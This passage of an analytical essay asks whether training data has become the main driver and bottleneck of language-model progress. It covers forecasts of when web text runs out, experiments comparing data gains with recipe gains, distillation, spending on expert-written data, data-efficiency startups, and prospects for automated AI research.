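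They found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and assumed that the largest in 2024 typically had 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026, well above DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Starting from 33 trillion in mid-2026, the same growth rate would lead to 300 trillion around the end of 2028. If published token counts keep growing as slowly as they have since 2024, they won't reach 300 trillion until about 2033.

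The forecast of 2028 therefore still looks reasonable, but nobody outside the leading companies can check it properly. Villalobos and colleagues also considered a scenario in which developers exhausted the supply in 2025 by training models on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. The published counts show no sign that this happened.

Private text could postpone the date. The team estimates that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using that text would violate people's privacy, and several competing companies control it. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

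### Better data or better models

Developers have also improved the text they use. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han reported an experiment to measure how much this had contributed to progress since 2019. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

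They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they varied the number of parameters and tokens to find the best split of the compute. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

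At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute requirement 12.0-fold and the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Because these gains multiply, a logarithmic scale suits them, and on that scale data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

Patel and Han found a smaller gain when they compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data than the separate gains would suggest. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains were 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold for recipes, which would multiply to nearly 1.9-fold a year, or 44-fold over six years. The two gains evidently overlap. If Patel and Han measured the data gain with the 2019 recipe, switching to the 2025 recipe afterwards saved only another 1.25-fold.

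Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That analysis covered 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one training run each. A sum can fit the scores reasonably well overall and still overestimate the improvement from combining the newest recipe with the newest data, so the 88% doesn't justify multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

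The experiment mainly tested text quality. By Chinchilla's ratio, a 10¹⁹-FLOP run suits a model with about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has around 9 billion tokens, so most runs needed little or no repetition. The newer collections helped because they contained text better suited to these tests, and their makers had far more of the web to choose from.

The calculation counts only the compute for the final training run, but developers also use compute to choose the text. A filter with 100 million parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to process a trillion tokens, 20 times as much as the largest run in the experiment. Simpler filters need much less, and developers can reuse the filtered text for many models, but a full comparison would have to include the compute used for filtering.

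Scale is a bigger problem, because the dense 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model used about 420,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text. Filtering too strictly would also force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the OLMES tests favor knowledge of ordinary English prose.

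Better recipes also make larger training runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed amount of compute can't show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a 2019 change that greatly reduced the memory needed for long inputs but made models slightly worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost performance while still using little memory.

### Where earlier progress came from

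Gundlach and colleagues studied an earlier period and measured loss instead of test scores. They wanted to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer to measure how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. In Patel and Han's results, the combined gain was also about a third of the product of the separate gains.

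They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. As they lowered the target loss, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to typical compute budgets for 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had advised, gave a further 3.7-fold saving, and smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold. The two large changes account for 88% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale.

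The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. It also conflicts with an earlier result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyzed past models statistically and found that new methods had hardly changed the exponents in the scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few kinds of network, but they trained them under controlled conditions, which makes it easier to isolate the cause of a difference.

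The two experiments are compatible. Patel and Han started in 2019, after the switch to transformers, and found a modest gain from later recipes, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on different data sets, so their results can't show how much the data contributed. They cite a study in which most older web collections differed in compute efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

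In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a researcher who writes as Beren had already predicted that data would matter more than recipes in recent years. Beren points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2 but performs much better, and attributes the improvement to more training text that resembles the tasks people care about. When someone on LessWrong cited Gundlach and colleagues in support, a co-author replied that their paper made no such claim, and that many recent improvements are hard to compare in a single unit because they affect particular abilities.

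### Why followers catch up

Patel offers another argument that data drives progress. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A follower can collect training data by asking a leading model questions and saving its answers, but it can't learn that model's training settings this way. If the settings were the main source of progress, Patel argues, followers would find it harder to catch up.

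Data spreads between developers. *Motif 3* describes a training mixture that grew from 19 data sets to 57 during the run and included everything Nvidia had released from its pretraining collection. In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Andrew Ho says that cheaper competitors such as Moonshot's Kimi can use distillation to close the gap at a fraction of the cost.

But training methods spread too, because developers publish them. Kimi K2's developers modified Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes using Muon the following year. Followers could therefore catch up quickly even if better training methods were the main source of progress. A more informative test would be for leading companies to stop outsiders from collecting their models' answers. If Patel's explanation is right, the gap would then widen even if everyone kept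 publishing their methods.

Distillation can copy a capable model cheaply, but the copy, like the Phi models, still depends on all the data used to train the original.

### Buying examples from experts

Companies now pay people to supply training material that the web lacks. Patel's essay mentions lawyers who write realistic merger documents and consultants who prepare market research. Beren describes replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb where models can practise, and recordings of people doing the same tasks. The essay puts the annual revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Patel estimates that the whole industry earns billions a year and will soon earn tens of billions. These figures are rough, as neither gives a detailed breakdown.

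Ho thinks AI companies will have to spend over $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. At $100 an hour, that would buy a billion hours of work, or about 500,000 years of full-time work.

He argues that models generalise poorly and that existing data sets barely cover most economically important skills. Much of this work is also hard to grade, because a recording of an expert doesn't show whether another approach would have worked as well. One of his first products will cover complex bioinformatics analyses, where he puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at about 30%.

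Ho has a financial interest in this forecast, since he left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a company that sells such data. The spending he predicts would still be a useful sign that data had become the main constraint. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

### Companies betting on less data

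The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two companies that hope to make much of this data collection unnecessary. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. It estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models, and it wants to narrow the gap with new training objectives. It may also replace gradient training.

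Jerry Tworek, the former OpenAI researcher who founded Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience after training. He was seeking $500 million to $1 billion in early 2026.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, reducing the data requirement 100-fold would mean making the loss from limited data about 5.4 times smaller at every data size. The best data saving in the Slowrun contest was 12.9-fold, over a weak baseline. If Core Automation achieved a 100-fold reduction, a model like K2-Horizon's would need about 220 billion tokens, still around 1,100 times what a person takes in. That reduction would postpone a text shortage by about five years if demand would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year.

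David Silver has left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the approach he and Sutton proposed, in which systems learn from their own experience. The company is trying to reduce the need for human data, a narrower aim than Core Automation's.

### Whether a text shortage would slow progress

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, told Fortune (2024) that limited data was a serious bottleneck because developers who reached that limit could no longer scale up their models efficiently. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for lack of data. The person who shared Beren's essay on LessWrong expects data to run out between 2028 and 2031, and progress to slow then unless companies have already built human-level AI.

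Villalobos and colleagues also expect the current approach to run out of text, but they think developers will probably find a way around it. They consider synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning the most promising options. Making models larger would also help for a while. With the original Chinchilla exponents and a fixed supply of text, ten times the compute would reach the same loss as about six times the compute with unlimited text. A hundred times the compute would match about 18 times, and even infinite compute would match only about 50 times.

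If compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. A data shortage that began in 2028 might therefore cause little disruption in its first year but a serious slowdown by its third, unless new methods changed the formula. Developers whose models are small for the amount of text they use would have more time before the slowdown, because they would gain more from adding parameters.

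Progress from pretraining may already have slowed somewhat. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) mentions reports of disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs, which people mostly blamed on a shortage of good text. It notes that the public evidence would also fit weaker returns to pretraining in general. Meanwhile, developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning, so a shortage of web text affects a smaller part of overall progress than it did in 2022.

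### Whether hard-to-check work will lag behind

Ho told Roytburg that models have advanced fastest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming, and that most other work is "still stuck". Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks models are becoming more specialised. He sees stagnation or even decline in writing and simple logic, which he attributes to a lack of clear rewards and complete data outside fields like programming, but he is only about 40% confident in this view. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't invent new kinds of causes to explain what they observe, and suggests giving them world models in which to run experiments.

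A commenter on Beren's essay makes the opposite forecast. Companies can identify a valuable skill, build training environments for it, include them in the next run, and repeat until models can do most jobs. The commenter thinks this might take about a decade, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. Training on enough skills might also make new ones easier to learn, so each would need less data than the last.

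These forecasts depend on how far a skill carries over to other tasks. If models need new data for every variation of a job, collecting it could remain expensive for decades. If a few hundred varied jobs prepare a model for most others, $100 billion might be more than enough. Patel expects models to do well at common tasks and less well at unpredictable ones. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

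### Whether AI can automate its own research

The AI companies plan to have automated researchers solve the problem of inefficient learning. This will work only if those researchers are good at research despite learning inefficiently themselves, and Patel's essay leaves open whether they could be. According to Roytburg, by late July 2026 Patel was arguing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could make compute ten times more expensive.

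Ho doubts this will happen soon. He thinks models lack research taste, meaning the ability to propose good experiments and recognise which results matter. He told Roytburg, "You can't reason your way to phenomena," a problem that also arises in the falling apple example.

AI research has an advantage over many other sciences, though, because a computer can run the experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that much of the past improvement in pretraining data is of a kind that automated researchers could find by experiment, for example by training models on different collections and comparing the results. If they could run thousands of these experiments, they wouldn't need to learn from as few examples as a person does. The reply to Beren's essay also suggests that automated research could produce any missing methods within a few years instead of decades.

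The compute those experiments need may limit how far this can go. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements saved much more compute in large models than in small ones, and they warn that some useful methods might look harmful in small tests. If so, automated researchers would need large training runs to recognise their best ideas, even if they could think of new ones quickly.
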